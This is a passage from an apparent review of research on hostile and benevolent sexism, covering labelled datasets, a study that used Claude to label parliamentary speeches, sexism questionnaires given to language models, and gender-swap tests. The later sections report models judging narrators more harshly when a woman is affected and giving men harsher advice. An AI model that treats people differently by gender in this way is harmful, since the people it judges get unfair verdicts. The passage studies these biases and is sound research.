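The most widely used recent dataset divides sexism into four categories rather than into hostile and benevolent. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built it for a public competition called Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), described in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. They collected 20,000 comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and trained 19 women to label them. About a quarter were sexist, and the labellers sorted these into threats (9%), derogation (47%), animosity (34%) and prejudiced discussion (10%), and then into eleven subcategories.

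Kirk and colleagues place benevolent sexism under animosity, their category for implicit or subtle sexism. They do not define categories by the speaker's motive, because it is hard to judge from a single comment. That reason is sensible, but the choice puts compliments in the same category as insults. The subcategory closest to benevolent sexism is "backhanded gendered compliments", which they illustrate with "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

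In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) counted how often the three people who labelled each comment did not all agree on its label.

| Subcategory of animosity | Comments | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Casual use of gendered slurs and insults | 910 | 30.5% |
| Gender stereotypes and supposedly fixed differences | 596 | 61.7% |
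| Backhanded gendered compliments | 91 | 72.5% |
| Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 68 | 55.9% |

Slurs make up more than half of the animosity category and backhanded compliments about 5%, so a classifier could miss every backhanded compliment and still find about 95% of the category. The 91 comments also do not measure how common benevolent sexism is online. Kirk and colleagues took the Reddit comments from communities such as incel forums and used slurs and toxicity scores to choose many of the comments, which favoured hostile text.

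Scores in the competition fell sharply as the categories became finer. The best system scored an average F1 of .87 at separating sexist from non-sexist comments, .73 on the four categories and .56 on the eleven subcategories. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the comments that all ten leading systems had got wrong. Several types were common among the sexist comments the systems had missed, including sexism that sounded positive, such as the remark that science "ain't hard" because women can do it too.

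Guo and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them small and all from 2023 or earlier, by asking them whether comments were sexist. The models recognised between 31% (WizardLM) and 82% (Mistral) of backhanded compliments as sexist. Five of the models did worse on backhanded compliments than on slurs, and three did slightly better. Most current models are far more capable, and the larger obstacle may be that people disagree about which comments are sexist.

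Researchers still use EDOS. *Explaining Matters* (2025) adds training data for the five subcategories with the fewest comments, which include backhanded compliments. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) also tests its method on EXIST 2025, a set of 10,034 English and Spanish posts labelled only as sexist or not. More examples of backhanded compliments should help, but a classifier trained on these labels still cannot produce separate hostile and benevolent scores.

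### Two centuries of parliamentary speeches

*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, published in August 2026, is the fullest attempt to label both forms in real text. It covers House of Commons speeches about women's right to vote and hold office. The researchers searched the official record for explicit terms such as "votes for women", and for "women" or "female" within 25 words of a voting-related term, and found 6,531 speeches from 1809 to 2004. This search selected speeches by topic, whereas Jha and Mamidi used phrases that selected text that was sexist in a particular way. The search could still miss relevant speeches. It missed one from 1920, in which a Mr Hopkins suggested that babies might be the next to demand the vote, because "women" and "vote" were too far apart.

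The researchers used an existing language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than training a new classifier. They gave it written definitions and each speech, with up to five speeches on either side for context. The model first classified whether the speaker supported or opposed women's political rights. It labelled 55% of the speeches irrelevant, mostly because the keywords had matched something else, such as a debate about male voters. It then labelled the remaining 2,942 speeches separately for hostile sexism and benevolent sexism. For each form it marked as present, it had to name a subtype from ambivalent sexism theory and quote the words that justified the label.

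Hostile and benevolent sexism should be labelled separately because one speech can contain both. Jha and Mamidi's classifiers had to put each tweet in a single class. A single class would not fit Henry Labouchere, who in 1894 opposed giving the vote to any woman and also called himself an advocate of "the domestic angel doctrine". The model found hostile sexism in 392 speeches, benevolent sexism in 706, and both in 212. If the two forms had been unrelated, about 94 speeches would have contained both. These counts give a correlation of about .28, which is between the ASI averages of .23 for men and .37 for women across 19 countries.

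#### How reliable the labels are

To check the model, two researchers, a man and a woman, each labelled the same random sample of 300 speeches. Half the speeches were longer than 890 words, and the work took each researcher about 40 hours. After discussing their disagreements, they agreed that 28 speeches contained hostile sexism and 54 contained benevolent sexism. Sixteen contained both, so 66 speeches were sexist in all.

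The model labelled only 14 of the 300 speeches as hostile sexism and 32 as benevolent sexism. When it labelled a speech as sexist, it was usually right (precision of .77 to .86), but it missed more than half of the speeches that people had labelled as sexist (recall of .43 to .46). It missed both kinds at about the same rate, identifying roughly 12 of the 28 hostile speeches and 24 of the 54 benevolent ones.

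The human labels are uncertain too. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 30 of 300 speeches as benevolent, but only 12 are the same speeches. They agree on those 12 and on the 252 that neither marked, or 88%. By chance alone they would agree on 82%, because each leaves most speeches unmarked. Kappa is therefore (.88 − .82) ÷ (1 − .82), or .33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

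| Comparison | Hostile κ | Benevolent κ |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators, before discussion | .30 | .27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the final labels | .54 | .46 |
| GPT-5 and the final labels | .51 | .47 |
| DeepSeek V3 and the final labels | .64 | .25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and the final labels | .42 | .38 |

Most of the models agreed with the final labels better than the annotators had agreed with each other. This does not make the models better judges, because the annotators had by then resolved their disagreements, which gave the models more consistent labels to match. Of the four models, DeepSeek V3 had the highest agreement on hostile sexism but the lowest on benevolent sexism.

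#### What supporters and opponents said

The model found sexist content in 54% of the speeches against women's representation and 21% of those for it. The table compares the model's results with the final human labels and leaves out speeches that argued on both sides.

| | For, model (2,167 speeches) | For, people (96) | Against, model (570) | Against, people (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sexism | 79% | 63% | 46% | 23% |
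| Hostile only | 2% | 1% | 20% | 33% |
| Benevolent only | 17% | 34% | 11% | 7% |
| Both forms | 2% | 2% | 24% | 37% |

People found more sexism than the model did, as its low recall would suggest, so its estimates of 54% and 21% are probably too low. In both sets of labels, supporters' sexism was nearly all benevolent, while opponents mostly used hostile sexism, often combined with benevolent sexism. In 1867, for example, Sir George Bowyer supported votes for women but thought it "manifestly indecorous" for them to attend the hustings, where candidates addressed crowds of voters. He proposed voting papers so that women could stay away.

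A measure of hostile sexism alone would have missed nearly all the sexism among supporters. A speaker's position on women's rights also poorly predicts whether the speech is sexist.

The contrast between the two sides may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same two people judged both the speaker's position and the sexism. In 1913, a Mr Goldman argued that the voting bill under debate covered too many subjects. The annotators read this as a delaying tactic and labelled the speech both opposed to women's suffrage and hostile, though the excerpt in the study contains no insult to women. The model classified it as irrelevant. If annotators tend to see hostility in any argument against women's suffrage, the two judgments are not fully independent.

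The model's instructions required benevolent sexism to use women's supposed virtues to justify restricting their roles. But one of the study's examples is a 1992 remark by Ian Paisley, who welcomed a female Speaker of the House and credited women with a tenderness that some men lack. The quoted words don't justify restricting women's roles, and could just reflect the women-are-wonderful effect.

Hostile sexism appeared in 60% of sexist speeches from 1870 to 1899, but in 27% to 30% after 1929. Benevolent sexism appeared in 74% to 83% of them throughout. The study suggests that open hostility became less acceptable in Parliament while patronising language did not. But falling opposition to women's suffrage probably explains some of the change. Opponents were the main source of hostile remarks, and their share of the relevant speeches fell from 35% in the late nineteenth century to 6% after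 1950.

### Benevolent sexism in negative speeches

Researchers often assume that benevolent sexism sounds positive. Jha and Mamidi built this assumption into their data by defining a benevolent tweet as a sexist tweet with positive sentiment. A sentiment program rated 83% of the benevolent tweets positive and 86% of the hostile ones negative, but the definition made this result close to guaranteed.

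The parliamentary study had no such requirement. The researchers ran a sentiment classifier on the 886 speeches in which the model had found sexism, to see whether the two labels merely reflected tone. The classifier rated 87% of the hostile speeches and 77% of the benevolent ones as negative. Among opponents of women's representation, the figures were 88% and 86%.

The 212 speeches containing both forms count towards both percentages, so hostile remarks might explain some of the negativity in the benevolent speeches, but not all of it. Even if all 212 were negative, about two-thirds of the speeches with only benevolent sexism would be negative too.

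One likely reason, as with the Reddit comments about politicians, is that most of the words are about other things. A speech that attacks a bill can be negative overall even if its sexist passage is flattering. The researchers did not report the tone of speeches without sexism, so this classifier may simply rate parliamentary debate as negative. Testing the quoted passages alone would show whether the benevolent remarks themselves are positive. Still, a researcher who searched only positive speeches for benevolent sexism would have missed most of it.

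### What annotators disagree about

Jha and Mamidi's three checkers agreed well on the benevolent tweets, with a kappa of .74. Their task was probably easier than that of the two annotators of the parliamentary speeches, since the tweets had been found through a short list of phrases. The speech annotators had to find benevolent sexism in long arguments about other things, and the study describes several cases in which they disagreed.

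In one case, two annotators disagreed over whether special treatment for women is sexist. In 1941, Ernest Bevin told Parliament that the government would not conscript married women into military service, partly because of the effect on men serving overseas. One annotator labelled the speech protective paternalism, while the other saw no sexism and thought it irrelevant. They eventually agreed on benevolent sexism, reasoning that the exemption excluded women whatever the intention. Someone who saw it as a practical wartime measure could reasonably disagree.

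Annotators can also agree that a speech is sexist but disagree about whether the sexism is hostile or benevolent. In 1923, Sir Arthur Steel-Maitland argued that women were useful in the police, but only for special work such as questioning small children. One annotator called this hostile because he denied that women could do a constable's ordinary duties. The other called it benevolent because he credited women with special abilities. They agreed to apply both labels, which is possible only if the labels are independent.

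Missing context causes other disagreements. Kirk and colleagues found that their labellers struggled to distinguish criticism of one woman from claims about women in general, and that a single comment often gave too little information to decide. Irony is a particular problem for models. In 1933, Sir Henry Croft remarked that Nancy Astor, the first woman to sit in the Commons, would be content with one vote for every woman. The annotators took the remark as sarcasm and labelled it hostile, but Claude took it as support.

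Differences in values also contribute to disagreement between annotators. Guo and colleagues asked their eight language models to use a psychological theory of moral values to argue both that each EDOS comment was sexist and that it was not. All eight did, and several appealed mainly to care and equality when criticising the comments and to values such as loyalty and authority when defending them. Many people sincerely hold the values on both sides, so training annotators better may not remove the disagreement. Researchers could instead publish each annotator's labels, as Kirk and colleagues did, so that others can see which cases people disputed.

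Training helps with consistency. Kirk and colleagues gave 200 comments to crowdworkers and to the 19 women they had trained. For the 57 sexist comments, the crowdworkers' majority vote matched the experts' subcategory 14% of the time, compared with 72% for the trained women. This makes crowdworkers a poor choice for labelling hostile and benevolent sexism separately.

### Content moderation and training data

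Online platforms often use toxicity scores to decide which comments to remove or send to a human moderator. Samory and colleagues tested Perspective, a scoring tool developed by Google's Jigsaw unit. On every set of tweets, it was worse at detecting sexism than any other method they tried, including the rule about gendered words. It gave sexist tweets from the benevolent set lower scores than non-sexist tweets from the hostile set. A platform that removed the highest-scoring posts first would therefore remove rude remarks about a television contestant before patronising remarks about women.

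Benevolent posts may also be shared more often. In Jha and Mamidi's data, counting retweets, each unique benevolent tweet appeared about ten times on average, and each unique hostile tweet 1.5 times. They suggest that people share benevolent sexism more because it seems harmless or romantic. However, the comparison is weak because the two sets came from different searches.

A moderation system with a class for benevolent sexism could wrongly flag more posts than it correctly flags, because most posts are harmless. Kirk and colleagues note that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of what people post. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are benevolently sexist, and a classifier finds 46% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, roughly the rate inferred from the parliamentary figures. It would flag 460 benevolently sexist posts and 2,970 others, so fewer than one in seven flagged posts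 would be benevolently sexist. A platform could still use the classifier to estimate how common benevolent sexism is, after correcting for the classifier's errors, but removing posts automatically would be hard to justify.

If developers filter a language model's training text by toxicity, the filter would probably remove hostile passages more often than benevolent ones, so a larger share of the remaining sexism would be benevolent. Nobody appears to have measured how filtering changes the balance between the two forms. Developers could check by having people label samples for both forms before and after filtering.

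## Sexism questionnaires given to language models

Researchers can give a language model the ASI and calculate hostile and benevolent scores as they would for a person. This is the most direct way to get both scores and is cheap enough for routine use. The *Psychometric Leaderboard*, a public website, ranks models by their answers to psychological questionnaires and colours low ASI scores green. The ranking is useful only if models with lower scores are also less sexist in ordinary use.

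To test this, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave the ASI to 17 models in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* Most were open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, but the set also included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The researchers sent each of the 22 statements in a separate prompt so that one answer could not affect the next. Each prompt contained the original instructions and the six answer options, with strict directions to choose one because models often refuse to give opinions on sensitive subjects. A program extracted the chosen number from each reply. They ran the test five times because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

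### An early test of GPT-4

Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the whole questionnaire in one prompt. They used three temperature settings. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely words more often, and at 0 it almost always picks the most likely next word. They wanted five completed questionnaires at each setting and allowed up to 50 attempts, because GPT-4 did not always answer. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

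| Temperature | Benevolent score | Hostile score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.33 (0.12) | 2.11 (0.31) |
| 0.5 | 2.62 (0.29) | 2.51 (0.15) |
| 1.0 | 3.20 (0.53) | 3.04 (1.00) |

The benevolent score was slightly higher at every setting, but with so few questionnaires the difference could easily be due to chance. Barua and colleagues were more puzzled that both scores rose with temperature, because extra randomness should spread the answers out without moving their average. They suggested that a higher temperature might loosen the developers' restraints on socially undesirable answers, but said they had no evidence for this.

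There are simpler possible explanations. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 5 average 2.5, so more randomness would pull a score of 2.1 up towards 2.5, but not above 3. A habit of agreeing could push it above 3, because agreeing raises the score on all but three of the 11 statements in each half of the ASI. A model that answered 4 to all 22 statements would score 3.18 on both halves, which is close to GPT-4's result at the highest temperature. Much newer models have replaced GPT-4, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

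### How stable the answers are

Jung and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways and measured consistency, the share of a model's answers that stayed the same. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" made little difference, and most models kept at least three-quarters of their answers. Rewording the statements and reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. The table shows ASI results for six of the models.

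| Model | Consistency after rewording | Consistency after reversing the options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .55 | .19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .74 | .27 |
| Mistral 7B | .42 | .31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .41 | .76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .68 | .86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | .68 | .91 |

For the rewording test, GPT-5 drafted new versions of the statements and two researchers corrected them. The researchers gave the original and reworded statements to 144 people in the United States. The models' consistency on the ASI was within the human range, even for models that changed more than half their answers. People changed many answers too, probably because some of the new statements meant something different. "Women should be cherished and protected by men" became "Men should provide a safe and nurturing environment for women", which someone who rejects the original could accept.

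Reversing the order of the options should not change a model's answers, because each number keeps its meaning. Yet Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in both orders only 19% of the time, barely more than the 17% expected from random choice among six options. A model that always chose the third option would never be consistent, since it would answer 2 in one order and 3 in the other. The larger models were much more consistent, so the problem may be small in current systems. It is serious for the smallest models, whose ASI scores may depend mostly on the order of the options.

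### Correlations with other questionnaires

In people, sexism scores correlate with racism and with certain moral views. To see whether this holds across models, Jung and colleagues also gave them a racism scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight someone gives to concerns such as fairness and respect for authority. Models with higher overall sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of about .5). Benevolent sexism correlated at .43 with the authority foundation, and hostile sexism had a weak negative correlation with fairness. All three correlations were in the direction expected from human studies.

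These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about .48 to be statistically significant, and models from the same family are not independent cases. One of the six authority statements is "Men and women each have different roles to play in society", so the authority scale partly measures beliefs about gender. The study also did not test whether authority correlates more strongly with benevolent sexism than with hostile sexism. That test would have shown whether the two halves of the ASI measure different things in models.

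Models may also have learned which opinions tend to go together without holding any of them. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and asked the models to predict those people's answers on six others. The correlations between scales in the predicted answers followed the human pattern but were stronger. The same knowledge could produce plausible correlations between a model's own answers.

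### Comparing ASI scores with reference letters

A stricter test is whether the ASI predicts what a model does when nobody asks about its opinions. Jung and colleagues had each model write reference letters for 24 women named Kelly and 24 men named Joseph, matched in age and occupation, a task adapted from an earlier study of letters. They counted words from five lists. Three contained stereotypically male words, for agency, ability and outstanding achievement, and two contained stereotypically female words, for communal qualities and hard work. For each list they calculated

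odds = words from the list ÷ all other words

separately for the men's and women's letters. For a male list, they divided the men's odds by the women's, and for a female list they did the reverse. A ratio above 1 therefore always indicates stereotyped wording. Suppose ability words make up 20 of every 1,000 words in the men's letters and 16 in the women's. The ratio is (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (16 ÷ 984), or about 1.26. The average of the five ratios was the model's letter score.

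Models that scored lower for sexism on the ASI tended to write more stereotyped reference letters, the opposite of what should happen if the ASI worked for models as intended. Scores on the racism scale also correlated negatively with bias in the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. Someone who used the ASI to choose the least sexist model for writing references could end up with one that writes some of the most stereotyped letters.

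The letter score also has problems. An earlier version of the study covered 13 models and lists letter scores for 12, ranging from 1.42 to 1.74. Eight of these lie between 1.64 and 1.74, so small differences could change the models' ranking. The list of communal words also includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about Kelly will use "her" many times, while a letter about Joseph will often use "his", which does not count. Unless the researchers removed pronouns before counting, which they do not mention, some of the apparent stereotyping comes from this difference in how pronouns are counted.

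### Why the letters do not test the two forms separately

Jung and colleagues used the benevolent and hostile scores for the correlations with moral views, but they compared the letters only with the combined ASI score, an average of the two, which they acknowledge is not ideal. The paper also does not list separate hostile and benevolent scores for each model. The result therefore does not show whether benevolent scores predict stereotyped letters, as this invented example illustrates.

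| Invented model | Hostile score | Benevolent score | Combined score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| D | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.8 |

The benevolent score ranks the models correctly, but the combined score reverses the order. Real models could show this pattern if training had removed hostile answers but left benevolent sexism in place.

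The letter score also averages different kinds of bias as if they were the same. Benevolent sexism should lead to more communal praise for women, while hostile sexism might lead to fewer words about their ability. The study had reason to separate the two forms, because it chose letters partly on the basis of Masser and Abrams's experiment on management candidates, in which only hostile scores predicted people's recommendations. A proper test would correlate each of the two ASI scores with each of the five word ratios, though with so few models, some of those ten correlations would be large by chance.

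### Turning a questionnaire into scenarios

In *Real Men are Tough*, Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues (2026) started from the Male Role Norms Inventory, a list of 49 statements about how men should behave, such as "When the going gets tough, men should get tough". They first asked five models to rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, though this agreement was not the study's main result. Agreement was generally low, and lowest in the larger models.

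They then wrote three short scenarios for each statement, 147 in all, with GPT-5 producing drafts that experts reviewed. In one, a man and a woman face a difficult situation. One talks about pushing through without complaint, and the other wants to slow down and recover. The model must say which of them is more likely to believe that men should get tough, or answer that there is not enough information. In the ambiguous version, the text does not reveal who said what, so the last answer is correct. The researchers measured bias in these cases as

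(times the model chose the man − times it chose the woman) ÷ number of cases

If a model chooses the man in 60 of 100 cases, the woman in 10 and neither in 30, its bias is .50.

The models usually guessed, and they guessed the man much more often than the woman. When the characters were called Person A and Person B, the models still guessed but favoured neither. Larger models more often declined to guess, yet had a stronger preference for the man overall. The results in Italian were similar. On a questionnaire alone, the larger models would have seemed less biased.

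Some of that contrast comes from the scoring. Leonardelli and colleagues counted a refusal as the strongest possible disagreement, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 14 of the 49 statements. Even if it had been neutral on the other 35, its average would have been 3.1, well below the midpoint of 4. In the scenarios, models also judge who is likely to hold a belief, not whether the belief is right. A model could pick the man because it has learned that more men than women believe men should be tough, which would stereotype individuals without endorsing the norm.

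This method could still help measure ambivalent sexism. Researchers could write scenarios based on the hostile and benevolent ASI statements and score the two sets separately, without asking a model for its opinion of women. To capture benevolent sexism, they would have to ask what the characters should do, since the belief is partly about how women ought to live.

### Explaining the mismatch

Jung and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training affects models' questionnaire answers more than their reference letters. "Women are too easily offended" obviously invites a sexist answer, while a request for a reference letter looks harmless. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study in German, fits this explanation. Most models rarely agreed with sexist statements, and agreement was highest among models that probably had little safety training, including "uncensored"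 ones. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* found a similar gap for values and personality. Models' questionnaire answers differed substantially from the replies they were likely to give to real users' questions, and seemed to reflect desired behaviour.

Caution can explain why a model with a low ASI score still writes stereotyped letters, but not why models with lower scores wrote more stereotyped ones. Model size might explain the second finding. In the earlier version's figures, letter scores rose slightly with size within the Gemma 3 family, from 1.42 for the smallest model to 1.59 for the largest, and rose less among the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. If larger models also give more acceptable answers to the ASI, size alone would produce a negative correlation between ASI scores and letter scores.

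The answer format probably explains some of the mismatch too. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models and found that response bias, such as a tendency to agree, influenced the answers more than any underlying trait did (*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, 2026). Such a tendency would distort ASI scores too, but distortions unrelated to a model's writing would usually push the correlation with letters towards zero, not make it negative.

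Models may also recognise the questionnaire. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires, not including the ASI. The models almost always identified the trait a statement measured (an average F1 of .94). GPT-5 could supply a missing keyword for 79% of the statements. When given a target score, it missed by only 0.1 points on average. Models can therefore adjust their answers to reach a requested score, but these results don't show that they do so without being asked.

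The ASI has been public since 1996, so it probably appears in most models' training data. A model trained on text about ambivalent sexism may reject "Women should be cherished and protected by men" because psychologists describe the statement as sexist in that text. Its benevolent sexism score would then be low even if it regularly gave women overprotective advice. Rewording the items makes simple recall less likely, but a model could still recognise the idea.

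A more basic objection is that a language model has no attitudes for a questionnaire to measure. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining features of personality and concluded that the answers fully met none of them. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that models' answers did not fall into the five groups that human answers do. Nobody appears to have run the same check on the ASI, so it is unknown whether models' answers divide into hostile and benevolent groups.

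Other studies find more consistency in the answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that questionnaire profiles are partly reproducible and differ between models, though they also vary with language and answer format. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, but notes that they may reflect common patterns in language rather than psychological states.

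The ASI could be useful to developers even if models have no attitudes, because a stable pattern of answers might still predict insults, unfair decisions or patronising advice. The combined score failed the one test of such predictions described here, and the benevolent score has not yet been tested this way. Comparing a model's two ASI scores and its responses to several writing tasks before and after safety training would show whether the training changes its writing or only its questionnaire answers.

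## Judgments that change when the gender in a scenario is swapped

When researchers use a sexism questionnaire to ask a model for its opinion of women, the model can give an acceptable answer and still treat women differently elsewhere. In a gender swap, they instead have the model judge a situation, then change only the gender of someone in the text and ask again in a fresh conversation. Suppose a model excuses a man who refuses to lend money to his brother, but blames him when the brother becomes a sister. Neither answer looks sexist alone, so researchers have to compare the two to see the bias.

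Because only the gender changes, a consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the gender or from something the model associates with it. But a swap does not show which verdict is right, so the same gap could mean that the model favours women or that it is unfair to men.

### Blame in 11,270 real conflicts

In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers chose 11,270 posts in which the narrator was in conflict with one other person and at least 70% of voters agreed on the verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each pairing of a male or female narrator with a male or female counterpart. Four models then judged whether the narrator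 was at fault in each version.

| Model | Comparisons in which the verdict changed | Share of changes in women's favour | Odds of blame when the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame when the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
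| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

Each post gives four comparisons, two that change the narrator's gender and two that change the other person's. A changed judgment counts as favouring women if the model blames the narrator only when the narrator is a man, or only when the other person is a woman.

Some verdicts would have changed even without a gender swap. When the researchers ran 150 unchanged posts five times each, the models gave their most common verdict in 90% to 99% of runs. Chance changes should favour men as often as women, so the surplus in women's favour is a better measure of the swap's effect than the total number of changes. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men, a surplus of 4.8% of all comparisons. The surplus for the four models ranged from 1.7% to 5.2%.

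#### What the odds mean

The odds of blame are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

If a narrator has a 20% chance of being blamed, the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 9.2 gives 2.3, which is about a 70% chance.

GPT-5 mini blamed male narrators in 14% of posts when the other person was a man and in 23% when the other person was a woman. The odds calculated from those two percentages less than double. The regression's odds ratio of 9.2 is higher because the regression gives every post its own starting level and estimates the change within a post. The chance of being blamed changes a lot only in borderline cases, and most of the conflicts are clear-cut. For example, if a narrator has a 0.01% chance of being blamed, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises it to only 0.09%, and the verdict stays the same.

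The other person's gender mattered much more than the narrator's. GPT-5 mini blamed female narrators in 13% of posts when the other person was a man and 21% when the other person was a woman. The figures for male narrators were similar. The model was therefore harsher on a woman in conflict with a woman than on a man in conflict with a man. Most of the effect comes from judging conduct more harshly when it affects a woman, and a small part comes from leniency towards women who misbehave.

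#### One case

In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. The partner enrols, then quits. When both are men, all four models excuse the narrator, and GPT-5 mini writes that the boyfriend's "decision to enroll or quit is on him, not you".

When the partner is a girlfriend, the responses from three of the four models blame the narrator. GPT-5 mini's response criticises him for pressuring her about her career decisions, though it also calls her behaviour childish. Llama's criticises him for putting his own finances above her educational goals. The responses treat the boyfriend's choice as his own responsibility, but hold the narrator partly responsible for the girlfriend's.

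This swap also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, which could affect the verdict. To check, Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romantic partners. Making the other person a woman still raised the odds of blame in every model, but by less. The increase fell from 8.1 to 4.2 times in Llama and from 2.7 to 2.1 times in Qwen. The smaller effect of a female narrator remained significant in three of the four models.

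The rewriting also introduced some errors. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, the other person always had the intended gender, but the narrator had it in only 92%. These errors would make the narrator's gender seem less important than it is, but an 8% error rate is too low to explain such a large difference between the two roles.

Reddit users voted only on the original posts, not the rewritten ones, so the study cannot show whether people would favour women as much. They had blamed the narrator in 44% of the posts where Llama's verdict turned against the narrator when the other person became a woman, compared with 17% of the posts where its verdict never changed. In some of the posts where the verdict turned, Llama's mistake may have been excusing the narrator when the other person was a man.

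### Sympathy, protection and the type of conflict

Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the other person in 15% of the posts on seven qualities, from 1 to 10, to see what else changed with that person's gender. The table gives the range of average changes across the four models.

| Rating of the other person | Change when that person becomes a woman |
|---|---|
| Sympathy | +0.42 to +0.50 |
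| Vulnerability | +0.30 to +0.61 |
| Need for protection | +0.31 to +0.52 |
| Reasonableness | +0.29 to +0.49 |
| Harm suffered | +0.29 to +0.47 |
| Control over the situation | −0.22 to −0.15 |
| Responsibility for the conflict | −0.55 to −0.34 |

The models rated women as needing more protection and having less control, which resembles benevolent sexism. They also rated women as more reasonable, which is closer to the women-are-wonderful effect.

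The researchers then tested which ratings rose most in the posts where the verdict turned against the narrator. Sympathy, reasonableness and harm had the most consistent links to these changes, each significant in three of the four models, while the need for protection had a significant link in only two. With a male narrator, GPT-5 mini's rating of the other person's reasonableness rose by 0.82 points where the verdict changed and 0.41 where it did not. Its rating of the need for protection rose by 0.47 and 0.30, respectively. The models gave these ratings in separate prompts, so they do not prove what caused the verdicts.

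In all four models, the extra blame for conduct affecting a woman was stronger in posts about communication and relationships and weaker in posts about family. After allowing for other themes, the surplus of changes in women's favour in GPT-5 mini was 7.3 percentage points higher in posts about marriage, 5.1 points higher in posts about housework and 4.7 points lower in posts about friends.

The researchers also told three of the models to answer as a person from one of 19 countries. The extra blame remained in every case. Krys and colleagues found in 2018 that the women-are-wonderful effect is smaller among people in more gender-equal countries, but the models' answers showed no clear pattern like this. Asking a model to play a person from a country may therefore not be a reliable way to learn what people there think.

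### Advice to people who have behaved badly

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get several paragraphs, which leave more room for tone than a verdict with a one-sentence reason. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, tested these longer answers with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly and asks for the model's opinion. In one, a narrator who keeps bees with a partner spends the money they had set aside for the bees' winter sugar.

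Language models wrote the scenarios with placeholders for the two people, and other models rejected any that hinted at gender. The researchers then added gender. In the intimate scenarios, they compared a man writing about his girlfriend with a woman writing about her boyfriend. In the public scenarios, such as disputes with colleagues or strangers, they changed only the opening words, "I am a man" or "I am a woman", and left the other person's gender unstated.

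Ten models answered, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also scored the answers. The table shows the average score for answers to men minus the average for answers to women.

| Measure | Intimate scenarios | Public scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words per answer | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Seriousness of the incident (1 to 5) | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Share of the answer that corrects or accuses | +14 points | +9 points |
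| Share of the answer that shows empathy for the narrator | −9 points | −4 points |
| Blaming the narrator entirely | +23 points | +6 points |

GPT-5.4 fully blamed 90% of the men and 68% of the women in the intimate scenarios, compared with 78% of the men and 76% of the women in the public ones.

The intimate scenarios swap both people's genders at once, so they cannot separate harshness towards men from concern for girlfriends. The Reddit results suggest that much of the gap comes from concern for girlfriends, and the smaller gap in public scenarios fits this. Si and colleagues suggest another reason for the smaller gap, which is that public disputes give a model less emotional background for excusing anyone.

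Gemini's scores could have reflected its own gender bias. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 as the scorer instead, the gap was in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three human annotators also compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority view matched Gemini's scores 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

### Violence to prevent a catastrophe

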